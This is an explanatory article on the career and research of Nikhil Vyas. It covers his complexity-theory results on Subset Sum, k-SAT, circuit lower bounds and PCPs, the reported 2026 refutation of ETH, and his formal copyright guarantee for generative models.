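# Nikhil Vyas: career and research, from complexity theory to machine learning

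## Education, positions and collaborators

Nikhil Vyas is a researcher at OpenAI. He trained as a complexity theorist and moved into machine learning around the end of his doctorate. His best-known work in machine learning is probably SOAP, a method for training language models. He also wrote a formal definition, with Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak, of what it means for a generative model not to copy a work in its training data. He lists two best-paper awards on his own page, both for theory: *On Super Strong ETH*, with Ryan Williams, at the SAT conference in 2019, and *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, with Mitali Bafna and Dor Minzer, at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) in 2025.

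Complexity theory studies how much time or memory any program needs to solve a given problem. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm or circuit (a fixed network of logic gates) of a given kind can solve a problem with less than a stated amount of resources. Lower bounds are so hard to prove that theorists often settle for conditional results, which hold only if some unproved hypothesis is true. A common hypothesis was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables meets every condition on a list, where each condition is an "or" of three variables or their negations.

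The hypothesis behind a conditional result may turn out to be false. For example, the k-Sum problem asks for one number from each of k lists so that the numbers add up to a target. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds, the exponent in the running time of any k-Sum algorithm must grow in proportion to k. Bansal, Garg and colleagues (2016) cite this known result as background in *Faster Space-Efficient Algorithms for Subset Sum, k-Sum and Related Problems*. In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation of ETH, announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The implication from ETH to k-Sum is still a correct theorem, but it is no longer a reason to think k-Sum is hard.

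In machine learning, a generative model is a trained system that takes a prompt and samples an output, such as text or an image, from a probability distribution. An optimizer is the rule that uses gradients to update a neural network's weights during training. A gradient is a list of numbers that measure how the error responds to a small change in each weight.

### IIT Bombay

The record starts at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, where Vyas lists having been a teaching assistant for Discrete Structures in fall 2015, under S. Akshay, and for Introduction to Computational Complexity in fall 2016, under Nutan Limaye. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Nikhil Vyas 0001*, gives the institute's department of computer science and engineering as a former affiliation. (The number distinguishes him from two other researchers of the same name, at BITS-Pilani in Goa and at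 the University of Missouri.) The public record does not show which degree he took in Bombay, or when.

Akshay was also his first research collaborator. In *On Regularity of Unary Probabilistic Automata*, Akshay, Genest and colleagues (2016) studied machines that read strings over a one-letter alphabet and move between states at random. Because there is only one letter, the nth power of a single matrix of transition probabilities determines how the machine behaves after n steps. They proved that if the eigenvalues of that matrix are distinct positive real numbers, the machine's language is regular, meaning that a finite automaton without randomness could recognise it. Even a slightly weaker condition allows non-regular languages.

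In 2017, Akshay, Nikhil Balaji and Vyas published a paper on the Skolem problem, which also involves powers of a matrix. The problem asks whether a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, where each term is a fixed linear combination of the ones before it, ever reaches zero. The collaboration continued after Vyas's time in Bombay, with a paper on Markov decision processes in 2018 and a second one on the Skolem problem in 2020.

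Vyas wrote the most prominent of the Bombay papers, on Subset Sum, with a different group of collaborators. Nikhil Bansal, Shashwat Garg and Jesper Nederlof were all at Eindhoven University of Technology when the four posted the paper in December 2016, and it appeared at STOC the next year. The Subset Sum problem is to decide whether some of n given integers add up to a target. Trying every subset takes about $2^n$ steps and very little memory. A classic alternative, meet-in-the-middle, splits the integers into two halves, tabulates the roughly $2^{n/2}$ subset sums of each, and looks for a pair that adds up to the target. This cuts the time to about $2^{n/2}$, but the tables take exponential memory. Researchers had long asked whether an algorithm could run faster than $2^n$ with memory only polynomial in n.

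Bansal and colleagues reduced the running time to about $2^{0.86n}$. They kept the two halves but stored no tables, instead recomputing each partial sum when needed and searching for a match with cycle-finding methods familiar from cryptography. For two lists of length N, this search takes about $N\sqrt{p}$ steps, where p measures repetition and is the sum of the squares of the number of times each value occurs in each list. Since N is $2^{n/2}$ here, the cost is at most $2^{0.5n} \cdot 2^{0.36n} = 2^{0.86n}$ when p is at most $2^{0.72n}$. If p is larger, a great many subsets must share their sums. They adapted an argument from additive combinatorics to show that there are then fewer than $2^{0.86n}$ distinct sums in total, so an existing low-memory algorithm, whose running time depends on the number of distinct sums, finishes within the same bound.

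However, the algorithm needs read-only access to exponentially many random bits, which do not count towards its memory. Vyas and his coauthors acknowledge that this is an unusual assumption in algorithm design, and they claim only "some progress" on the open question. Vyas returned to Subset Sum at MIT, in a 2021 paper with Ce Jin and Ryan Williams.

### MIT

Vyas joined the theory of computation group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and earned a doctorate under Williams, who had studied under Manuel Blum at Carnegie Mellon. Williams originated a method that turns faster algorithms for analysing circuits into lower bounds against the same circuits, and much of Vyas's thesis extends that method. The public record doesn't show when Vyas started at MIT. Vyas last held a teaching post in Bombay in fall 2016 and first held one at MIT in spring 2019.

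Vyas writes that he finished his PhD in 2022, but MIT's library gives February 2023 as the issue date of his thesis, Vyas (2023), *Satisfiability Algorithms and Connections between Algorithms and Circuit Lower Bounds*. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's page *Richard Ryan Williams* also lists 2023. Vyas may have completed the work in 2022 and received the degree early the next year, which would explain the difference, but this is a guess. 2023 is the date to cite for the thesis.

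During these years Vyas also published on subjects well outside his thesis. In 2019 he and co-authors including Virginia Vassilevska Williams wrote two papers on approximating distances in graphs. He published a cryptography paper on secure computation over incomplete networks in 2020, and two papers with Ronald Fagin and others in 2021 and 2022 on how many quantifiers ("for all", "there exists") a logical formula needs to express a property. He also assisted in three MIT courses. The last was Advanced Complexity Theory, with Williams, in spring 2022.

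### The change of field

By then Vyas had begun moving into machine learning. The first sign was a 2018 paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which Bafna, Jack Murtagh and Vyas addressed adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to make a system go wrong. They used a Fourier transform that tolerates corruption in a limited number of coordinates, so it was still recognisably a theorist's paper. Vyas published nothing else of the kind for more than three years.

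In June 2022, Vyas posted a paper with Yamini Bansal (not the Bansal who co-authored the Subset Sum paper) and Preetum Nakkiran on the limits of the neural tangent kernel, a simplified mathematical model of how wide networks learn. Vyas's last MIT teaching post was also in 2022. The copyright paper came out in February 2023, the same month MIT issued the thesis.

Vyas continued to publish in theory after that. A paper with Williams on oracles and lower bounds appeared in 2023, and Vyas posted the prize-winning work with Bafna and Minzer in July 2024, well into the postdoc. The dblp entry for the conference version lists a fourth author, Zhiwei Yun. The focus nonetheless shifted sharply to machine learning. Vyas lists 17 machine learning papers, all but one from June 2022 or later, and 18 theory papers, all but two of which had appeared by the end of 2022.

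### Harvard and the Kempner Institute

Several research groups shared Vyas's postdoctoral post at Harvard. Harvard SEAS's *Nikhil Vyas*, a profile on the site of Cengiz Pehlevan's research group, lists him as "Postdoctoral fellow (joint with Barak, Janson and Ba groups)". Barak is a computer scientist, Lucas Janson is a statistician, and Demba Ba works in electrical engineering and bioengineering. Because the profile is on Pehlevan's site, "joint with" may mean that his group shared the post too. Kakade also lists Vyas among his former postdocs, in *Sham M. Kakade Group*. These descriptions could both be accurate, since the faculty all worked within or alongside the Harvard Machine Learning Foundations Group. That group's members' page lists Vyas as a postdoctoral fellow, along with many of his later co-authors, and includes Yamini Bansal and Nakkiran among its former students.

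Two papers that Vyas wrote with Sham Kakade do not list Vyas under the Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence, a Harvard research institute. Kakade co-directs the institute and joined the Harvard faculty in spring 2022, according to the Kempner Institute's *Sham Kakade*. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) lists Kakade under both the engineering school and the institute, but Vyas under the engineering school alone. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) lists three authors under the institute and Vyas under the computer science department.

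The Kempner Institute treats some of the joint research as its own. Its *Annual Report* (2025) describes four studies that Vyas co-wrote, on predicting losses across datasets, on batch sizes, on how several recent optimizers relate to accelerated gradient descent, and on mixture-of-experts models, and credits them to other co-authors. So he regularly co-wrote papers with Kempner researchers, but there is no record of him being a member or fellow of the institute.

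### OpenAI

Vyas and Kakade both list OpenAI as Vyas's current employer. Neither gives a start date, so it has to be inferred from affiliations on papers. These are imperfect evidence because authors often list the institution where they did the work, even if they have since moved.

Vyas most likely moved from Harvard to OpenAI between about February and October 2025. The October limit is firm because two papers from that month place him at OpenAI. Abreu and colleagues note that he was then at the company, and *Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) lists it as his affiliation while noting that he did the work as a Harvard postdoc. The February limit is less certain because it rests on an undated technical report, *Improving SOAP Using Iterative Whitening and Muon* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues), which lists him at Harvard and cites a paper that first appeared in February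 2025.

There is even less information about the job itself. Vyas calls himself "a researcher at OpenAI" and says that his current research is on deep learning, most recently on the optimization of neural networks. He names no team or project, and the papers he lists come from before the move or from work he did at Harvard, so they are not a reliable guide to what he does at the company.

### Collaborators

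Nearly all the papers have several authors. The table covers everyone who shares three or more papers with Vyas on his own list.

| Co-author | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Sham Kakade | 10 | Optimizers, scaling of language models, copyright |
| Depen Morwani | 8 | Optimizers, batch size, network width |
| Ryan Williams | 5 | Satisfiability, circuit lower bounds, Subset Sum, logic |
| S. Akshay | 4 | Automata, the Skolem problem, Markov decision processes |
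| Mitali Bafna | 4 | Hardness of approximation, proof checking, adversarial examples |
| David Brandfonbrener | 4 | Optimizers, predicting losses across datasets, mixture-of-experts models |
| Boaz Barak | 3 | Copyright, training noise, uncertainty in language models |
| Lucas Janson | 3 | Shampoo and SOAP, transformers as decision-makers |
| Eran Malach | 3 | Shampoo, predicting losses across datasets, mixture-of-experts models |
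| Rosie Zhao | 3 | Optimizers, training noise |

The list leaves out the two papers from October 2025, which would raise the totals for Kakade and Morwani by two each. Vyas moved from theory to machine learning over several years, and Bafna is the only collaborator listed under both.

All 18 theory papers list their authors alphabetically, as is the custom in that field, so the order doesn't show who contributed what. In machine learning, the first name usually marks the lead author, and an asterisk marks equal contribution. Vyas is listed first or has an asterisk on 12 of the 17 machine-learning papers, including SOAP, where Morwani is an equal contributor.

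### Public statements

Vyas does not appear to have given any talk or interview, or published any post, on AI risk or policy. The nearest thing is a blog post, *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Barak, 2023), which Barak wrote on behalf of himself and his coauthors on the copyright paper, Vyas and Sham Kakade. Barak expressly limits the post to infringement by a model's outputs and sets aside privacy, trademarks and fair use. MIT also hosted a seminar on the same work. MIT CSAIL's notice, *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, doesn't name the speaker, but it describes the research as "joint work with Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak", which makes Vyas the obvious candidate. The abstract is purely technical.

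## Theorems on satisfiability and circuits

Much of the theory Vyas wrote at MIT is about k-SAT, the version of 3-SAT in which each condition, or clause, may involve up to k variables. Here is a small 3-SAT formula:

$$(x \lor y \lor z) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y \lor z)$$

The first clause rules out only the assignment where all three variables are false. The second rules out only the one where x and y are true and z is false. The other six of the eight assignments satisfy the formula. To solve k-SAT, an algorithm only has to decide whether a satisfying assignment exists. For the counting problem #SAT, it has to find how many there are, which is six here.

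Trying every assignment to n variables takes about $2^n$ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is a constant c > 0 such that every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. Under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), the possible savings over brute force vanish as clauses get longer, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps. SETH implies ETH, so a refutation of ETH also refutes SETH.

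A Boolean circuit, like a formula, is satisfiable if some input makes it output 1. Circuits are also a model of computation. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every input length takes a family of circuits, one per length, and the circuits in a family don't need to have anything in common. This freedom makes lower bounds against circuits very hard to prove. In *Algorithms for Circuits and Circuits for Algorithms*, a survey from around 2014, Williams notes that no one had yet ruled out that circuits with 5.1n gates, for inputs of length n, could solve every problem in NP (the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly).

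### From faster algorithms to lower bounds

Williams's method derives such lower bounds from satisfiability algorithms. Let C be a class of circuits, such as all circuits of constant depth built from certain gates. Suppose that for every k, some algorithm decides whether a C-circuit with n inputs and $n^k$ gates is satisfiable in about $2^n/n^k$ steps. Then polynomial-size C-circuits cannot solve every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Such an algorithm saves little compared with trying all $2^n$ inputs. With 1,000 inputs and k = 3, it still takes about $2^{970}$ steps instead of $2^{1000}$.

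The proof is by contradiction, and Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Lower Bounds Against Sparse Symmetric Functions of ACC Circuits*, sketch a version of it. In outline:

1. Assume that polynomial-size C-circuits do solve every problem in NEXP.
2. Take any problem that a nondeterministic machine solves in $2^n$ steps. Such a machine guesses a certificate and then checks it, and the certificate may be about $2^n$ bits long. Under the assumption, an "easy witness lemma" guarantees a certificate with a short description: a small circuit that outputs bit i when given the number i.
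3. The machine can therefore guess the small circuit instead of the whole certificate.
4. Checking the certificate means checking that none of roughly $2^n$ small conditions fails. Another circuit, with about n inputs, takes the number of a condition and outputs 1 if that condition fails. The certificate is valid exactly when this second circuit is unsatisfiable.
5. The satisfiability algorithm settles that in slightly fewer than $2^n$ steps. A nondeterministic machine can now do any $2^n$-step nondeterministic job in less time, which contradicts the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem. So the assumption is false.

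Any saving that outweighs the overhead of the translation steps is enough for the contradiction. Williams used the method to prove that NEXP does not have polynomial-size ACC⁰ circuits. ACC⁰ circuits have constant depth and use AND, OR and NOT gates, plus gates that test whether the number of 1s among their inputs is divisible by some fixed m. In 2018 Cody Murray and Williams showed that a larger saving on larger circuits gives a hard problem in a much smaller class, Quasi-NP, where checking a solution takes only $n^{(\log n)^{O(1)}}$ steps.

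In his thesis, Vyas showed that this method does not relativize. A proof relativizes if it still works when every machine and circuit in it has the same oracle, an imaginary extra instruction that answers any question about one fixed problem in a single step. Vyas constructed oracles for which the step from algorithms to lower bounds fails. Theorists have known since 1975 that relativizing proofs cannot settle whether P equals NP, but this barrier does not apply to the method.

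The thesis also shows that lower bounds that hold with every oracle exist exactly when a problem called MISSING-STRING has suitable uniform circuits, meaning circuits that an algorithm can efficiently construct. In MISSING-STRING, the input is an incomplete list of strings of some length, and the task is to produce a string of that length that is not on the list. This equivalence turns several open questions about oracles into concrete questions about circuits.

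### What counting adds

Williams's method originally required a satisfiability algorithm for a class of circuits at least as powerful as the class in the lower bound. Vyas and Williams showed that a #SAT algorithm for one class gives a lower bound against a class that may be more powerful. Several of the earlier lower bounds already came with #SAT algorithms, so new results followed without any new algorithm.

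Each circuit in the larger class feeds the outputs of many C-circuits into one extra gate. That gate must be symmetric, meaning its output depends only on how many of its inputs are 1, and sparse, meaning it outputs 1 for only a constant number of those totals. The simplest example is exact majority, which outputs 1 when exactly s of its inputs are 1.

Suppose a circuit D applies exact majority to t smaller circuits $C_1, \dots, C_t$. Vyas and Williams consider

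$$E(x) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} C_i(x) - s\right)^2$$

This is zero when D outputs 1, and otherwise a whole number between 1 and $(t+s)^2$. Expanding the square gives products $C_i(x)\,C_j(x)$, and each product is the circuit "$C_i$ and $C_j$". Summing E over all $2^n$ inputs therefore reduces to about $t^2$ counting problems for C-circuits, and the #SAT algorithm solves each of them faster than brute force.

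The total gives only a rough count of the inputs on which D outputs 0, since each such input can contribute anything from 1 to $(t+s)^2$. With an exact count, they could have used Williams's earlier theorem directly. To make the rough count sufficient, they used error-correcting codes and probabilistically checkable proofs to widen the gap between the two cases that the algorithm must distinguish, until the gap was larger than the error in the count.

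The resulting theorem is that Quasi-NP does not have polynomial-size circuits with an exact majority gate on top, an ACC⁰ circuit in the middle and threshold gates at the bottom, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. The theorem is unconditional because the #SAT algorithm it needs already exists. It was the first nontrivial lower bound against circuits of this kind. Vyas and Williams conjectured that the same holds for every symmetric function, sparse or not. Proving this would be a big advance, because the best lower bound known in 2020 for circuits made of just two layers of symmetric gates was about $n^2$.

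### Super Strong ETH

The best k-SAT algorithms known at the time saved less and less as k grew. In Vyas and Williams (2020), *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a short summary of this line of work, they point out that backtracking, local search and an algebraic technique called the polynomial method all reach $2^{n(1-c/k)}$ steps for some constant c, and that none does better. Perhaps, then, nothing does. Williams had given this possibility a name in a 2015 talk. The Super Strong ETH says that k-SAT has no algorithm with running time

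$$2^{n\left(1-\frac{f(k)}{k}\right)}$$

for any function f that grows without limit.

Vyas first studied random formulas, where each clause is a uniformly random choice from all possible clauses. A clause with k variables rules out one assignment in $2^k$. If there are noticeably fewer than about $2^k \ln 2$ clauses per variable, almost every formula is satisfiable, and if there are noticeably more, almost none is. In either case an algorithm can simply guess the answer. Researchers had conjectured that the hardest random formulas lie at the threshold between the two. Vyas (2018), in *Super Strong ETH is False for Random k-SAT*, gave an algorithm that is correct with high probability at any ratio of clauses to variables and runs in time

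$$2^{n\left(1-\Omega\left(\frac{\log k}{k}\right)\right)}$$

where Ω hides a constant factor. Here f(k) is proportional to log k, which grows without limit, so the hypothesis fails for random formulas.

Ramamohan Paturi, Pavel Pudlák and Francis Zane had published the algorithm, known by their initials as PPZ, about twenty years earlier, in the late 1990s. It sets the variables one at a time. If the earlier choices leave a clause that only one value of the next variable can make true, PPZ uses that value. Otherwise it flips a coin. If earlier choices force $z$ of the $n$ variables in this way, a single run finds a given solution with probability at least $2^{-(n-z)}$, so about $2^{n-z}$ runs are enough.

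Vyas added a lower bound on the number of forced variables. He began with planted formulas, which are made by picking a hidden solution and then drawing only clauses that it satisfies. He proved that, except with exponentially small probability, at least a constant multiple of $n \log k / k$ variables are forced. Planting favours formulas with many solutions, so planted formulas differ slightly from ordinary random ones. But near the threshold the average satisfiable formula has at most $2^{O(n/2^k)}$ solutions, so the bias is small enough that the result also holds for ordinary random formulas.

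This left open whether random formulas at the threshold are easier than the worst ones or the Super Strong ETH is false. They are easier for PPZ, at least, because other researchers had already constructed formulas on which PPZ does no better than $2^{n(1-O(1/k))}$. In 2019, Andrea Lincoln and Adam Yedidia announced a faster algorithm for random formulas, with $\log^2 k$ in place of $\log k$ in the exponent.

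The prize-winning paper at SAT 2019 added a theorem about Unique k-SAT, the special case where the formula has at most one solution. This case could plausibly have been easier. Earlier reductions from k-SAT to Unique k-SAT lost a factor of at least $2^{O(n \log k/k)}$ in running time, which is as large as the savings at stake. The reduction that Vyas and Williams found loses much less: if Unique k-SAT has an algorithm with running time $2^{n(1-f(k)/k)}$, then k-SAT has one with running time

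$$2^{n\left(1-\frac{f(k)}{k}+O\left(\frac{\log f(k)}{k}\right)\right)}$$

For example, if f(k) = log k, the loss involves only log log k. So the Super Strong ETH is false for formulas with a unique solution exactly when it is false in general, and anyone trying to refute it could focus on those formulas, for which algorithms are often easier to analyse.

### The refutation of ETH

On October 26, 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted ETH, and Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described the result two days later in a blog post, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For every fixed k, OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a k-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses is satisfiable, and even counts its solutions, in time

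$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O\left(\frac{n \log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)}$$

The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ tends to zero as n grows, so for every c > 0 the algorithm eventually runs in less than $2^{cn}$ time. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still about two thirds when n is $2^{100}$, and the O hides a constant factor that multiplies it.

The algorithm has no practical use, because no computer could store a formula large enough for it to improve on exhaustive search. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated the required size from the paper's own parameters. The version in the main text uses exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. The version that achieves the stated running time, given in an appendix, does the same on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

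OpenAI also published a proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH, written in the proof-checking language Lean. Szeider checked that the Lean statement expresses the intended result. Human mathematicians have since found simpler arguments. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports an 18-page, self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. They used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas were their own.

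According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI is to work with Williams, Paturi and Russell Impagliazzo to verify and study the proof. Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced ETH in 1999. OpenAI told the theorists about the refutation before releasing it, according to an open letter, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*.

### What happens to Vyas's theorems

The unconditional theorems still hold, including the circuit lower bound with Williams and the low-memory Subset Sum algorithm from 2016. The refutation doesn't make the Subset Sum algorithm obsolete. According to Computational Complexity, translating Subset Sum into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new satisfiability algorithm gives no speedup, and the fastest known methods still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps.

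Williams's method turns satisfiability algorithms into lower bounds, but it can't use the new algorithm directly for circuits of polynomial size. The algorithm handles formulas with clauses of fixed length, and the usual translation of a circuit into 3-SAT adds a variable for every gate. For a circuit with n inputs and $n^2$ gates, the new algorithm would then be far slower than trying all $2^n$ inputs.

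Theorems that assume ETH or SETH no longer support their conclusions, as with the k-Sum bound. A standard consequence of SETH is that no algorithm can find two orthogonal vectors among n vectors of moderate dimension much faster than by comparing all pairs, which takes about $n^2$ steps. This may well still be true, since the failure of SETH does not supply a faster algorithm. The same reasoning applies to the lower bounds in the two papers on graph distances that Vyas co-wrote in 2019. Where their bounds for quantities such as the diameter (the largest distance between two points) rest on SETH, they have lost their premise but have not been shown to be false. The papers' approximation algorithms are unaffected.

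Vyas's results on k-SAT remain correct, but OpenAI's new algorithm improves on them for large enough n. It runs faster than $2^{cn}$ for every c > 0, which refutes the Super Strong ETH for all formulas, random or not, and so settles the question behind Vyas's results. The reduction to Unique k-SAT is no longer needed to refute that hypothesis. On formulas small enough to fit in a computer, PPZ is still the better algorithm, because it beats exhaustive search and OpenAI's does not.

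### Checking a proof by reading two symbols

Vyas's most recent theory prize is for a theorem about probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs). A PCP is a proof written so that a checker can read only a few randomly chosen symbols and still have a good chance of catching a false proof. SIGACT, the professional body for theoretical computer science, lists the paper as one of four best papers at STOC 2025, along with one by Williams.

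In *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (Bafna, Minzer and colleagues, 2024), the checker reads just two symbols of the proof. One can picture the proof as a network with a label on each point and a rule on each link restricting which pairs of labels are allowed. The checker picks a random link, reads the labels at its two ends and tests the rule. An efficient procedure turns any 3-SAT formula into such a network. If the formula is satisfiable, some labelling obeys every rule. If it isn't, no labelling obeys more than a fraction δ of the rules, so the checker accepts a false proof with probability at most δ. This bound is called the soundness of the PCP, and lower values are better.

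The network should also not be much larger than the formula, and for a long time it was difficult to achieve this together with a small δ. The standard way to reduce δ is parallel repetition, which combines t questions into one, but it raises the size of the network to the power t. In 2007 Irit Dinur constructed PCPs of quasi-linear size, meaning n times a power of log n, but with soundness close to 1 (0.99, for example). Andrej Bogdanov showed that Dinur's technique cannot bring the soundness below 1/2. Dana Moshkovitz and Ran Raz achieved small soundness, but with a larger network, of size $n \cdot 2^{\Theta(\sqrt{\log n})}$.

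Bafna and colleagues achieved both at once. For any δ > 0, they constructed a network of size at most $n(\log n)^C$ with a fixed number of possible labels, where C depends only on δ.

Their idea was to do parallel repetition on a small, carefully chosen selection of question groups instead of all of them. The selection comes from a high-dimensional expander (the HDX of the title), a sparse network that is very well connected both overall and within the neighbourhood of each point. Two groups of researchers, one of which included Bafna and Minzer, had recently shown that such selections work, but only if the original rules already sit on the links of an expander. Bafna and colleagues found a way to move the rules there. Two points that used to share a link may end up far apart in the expander, so they compare labels by sending messages along paths. A false proof can corrupt some of the links,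 so the team designed routes on which all but a fraction O(ε) of the messages still arrive correctly when an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the links. A last step uses existing techniques to cut the number of possible labels to a constant.

The routing problem comes from distributed computing, where the aim is to let most pairs of computers communicate reliably over a partly compromised network. Vyas had worked on it before, and the paper's stated inspirations include his 2020 paper with Siddhartha Jayanti and Srinivasan Raghuraman on secure computation over incomplete networks.

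The main theorem needs no unproved hypothesis, but several of its corollaries assumed ETH, including one about approximating 3-SAT. If every clause of a 3-SAT formula has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. The corollary says that under ETH, it takes at least $2^{n/(\log n)^C}$ steps to tell satisfiable formulas from those where no assignment satisfies more than slightly over 7/8 of the clauses. The corollary can no longer rely on ETH, but the lower bound could still be true, because for any C above 1/2 it is smaller than the running time proved for OpenAI's algorithm.

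## A formal guarantee against copying by generative models

Under US law, someone who sues for copyright infringement must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to its original elements. Two poets who independently write the same poem each hold a copyright, because neither copied the other. Users of a generative model can't easily claim independent creation, because the training data may well include the copyrighted work, and they usually can't check whether an output resembles something in that data.

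In their 2023 paper, Vyas and colleagues sought a guarantee that could replace that check. They compare the model with one trained without the work. If the two behave almost alike, the model is hardly more likely to copy the work than the other model, which could do so only by accident. The guarantee covers only outputs, not whether training is fair use (a US exception that permits some copying without permission), and they state that it cannot rule out infringement in all settings.

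### Near access-freeness

For each copyrighted work C, choose a "safe" model trained without access to C. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model p answers prompt x with output y. Then p is k-near access-free (k-NAF) if, for every work C and every prompt x,

$$\max_y \log_2 \frac{p(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x)} \le k$$

The left-hand side is the maximum divergence between the two distributions, in bits. The bound means that no output is more than $2^k$ times as likely under p as under the safe model.

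The bound on copying follows in one step. Let V be the set of all outputs substantially similar to C. The inequality holds for each output in V, so adding up the probabilities gives

$$p(V\mid x) \le 2^k \cdot \mathrm{safe}_C(V\mid x)$$

The bound holds whatever V contains, so it applies under any standard of similarity a court uses. If k is 20 and the safe model copies with probability $2^{-300}$, then p copies with probability at most $2^{-280}$, which is about a million times larger but still negligible.

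But the safe model's probability of copying isn't always small. If a prompt contains a full poem and asks for it back, the safe model will copy it too. Vyas and colleagues accept this outcome and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor, for which nobody would blame the software.

They also consider a looser version that uses the KL divergence, which averages the log-ratio over the outputs of p instead of taking its maximum. This version gives a similar bound only if the log-ratio is rarely far from its average.

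### Comparison with differential privacy

NAF resembles differential privacy, the standard mathematical definition of privacy for algorithms that learn from personal data. A training algorithm is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any resulting model by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$.

Differential privacy and NAF address different harms. One bit of information can violate someone's privacy if it reveals a medical diagnosis, regardless of the wording. Copying a few bits of a novel does not infringe its copyright, which covers only the author's expression and only above a minimum amount. Differential privacy also restricts the model itself, so weights that encoded the whole training set would violate it, whereas NAF restricts only the outputs. Differentially private training normally requires adding noise, but Vyas and colleagues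 can achieve NAF with any training method without adding noise.

NAF is also one-sided, because it limits only how much *more* likely an output becomes. Suppose a model trained on a certain image outputs it once in 10,000 attempts, and a model trained without it does so once in 100 million. A NAF model can output the image at the lower rate. A two-sided condition would require a rate close to both, but any rate differs from at least one of them by a factor of 100 or more.

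### Combining two models

Training a separate safe model for every copyrighted work would be hopelessly expensive. Vyas and colleagues need only two models, provided that each work appears in just one training example. They split the data into halves and train a model on each, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Every work is missing from at least one half, so at least one of the two models is safe for it. What remains is to find a model close to both. Their algorithm, CP-Δ, takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and renormalises:

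$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y\mid x),\, q_2(y\mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the sum of the minimums over all outputs. If only one of the models has memorised a text, the other gives it a tiny probability, and the minimum is tiny too. For example, suppose each model recites its own memorised work half the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the other. The minimum keeps only the shared behaviour, so the combined model never recites either work.

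By construction, p(y|x) is at most $q_1(y\mid x)/Z(x)$, and likewise for $q_2$, so k is at most $\log_2(1/Z(x))$. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals $(a + b - |a-b|)/2$. Summing this over all outputs gives Z(x) = 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two models: half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. Hence

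$$k \le -\log_2(1-d)$$

If d is 0.75, then Z is 1/4 and k is at most 2 bits. Even if d is 0.999, k is less than 10 bits. The combined model also stays within distance d of both $q_1$ and $q_2$, so if those two models are similar, its quality can't fall far below theirs, although each was trained on only half the data.

For long texts or images, computing Z would require summing over too many possible outputs to be practical. A second algorithm, CP-k, avoids this sum. It draws an output from a model p, which can be any model, including one trained on all the data. It accepts the output if its probability under p is at most $2^k$ times its probability under each of $q_1$ and $q_2$. Otherwise it draws again.

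If CP-k accepts a fraction ν of the draws, the result is NAF with $k + \log_2(1/\nu)$ bits, and each output takes 1/ν draws on average. Rejecting half the draws weakens the guarantee by only one bit. Lowering the threshold k causes more rejections, so the developer has to balance the two.

### The experiments

Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on images. They started with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images, and added many copies of two images that stood in for copyrighted works. The copies made up about 2% of the new dataset. They split the dataset into halves, with the copies of each image in a different half, and trained one diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on all the data and one on each half. The model trained on all the data reproduced both added images, and each of the other two reproduced the one in its half.

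With k set to 500, CP-k rejected the copies, which made up 3.5% of the full model's outputs. The log-ratios formed two separate clusters, and the higher one contained exactly the images that closely resembled a planted one. The team found no copies among 2,000 outputs that passed the filter, compared with the roughly 70 there would have been without it.

The team estimates that a good model gives a typical CIFAR-10 image a probability of about $2^{-7680}$, so even when a k of 500 multiplies this by $2^{500}$, the bound for an exact copy is below $2^{-7000}$. The estimate does not cover near-copies, which are far more numerous and can also infringe. The count of 2,000 outputs is therefore better evidence than the bound, though it comes from an easy case, because the planted images were repeated so often that they stood out.

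For text, the team trained pairs of small language models on separate parts of C4, a large collection of web pages, and combined each pair with CP-Δ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The combined models predicted text slightly better than the individual models, each trained on half the data. Cross-entropy loss, for which lower is better, fell from 3.20 to 3.16 for models with 350 million parameters and from 3.87 to 3.78 for models with 125 million. The improvement may come from averaging two models. The comparison does not include a single model trained on all the data.

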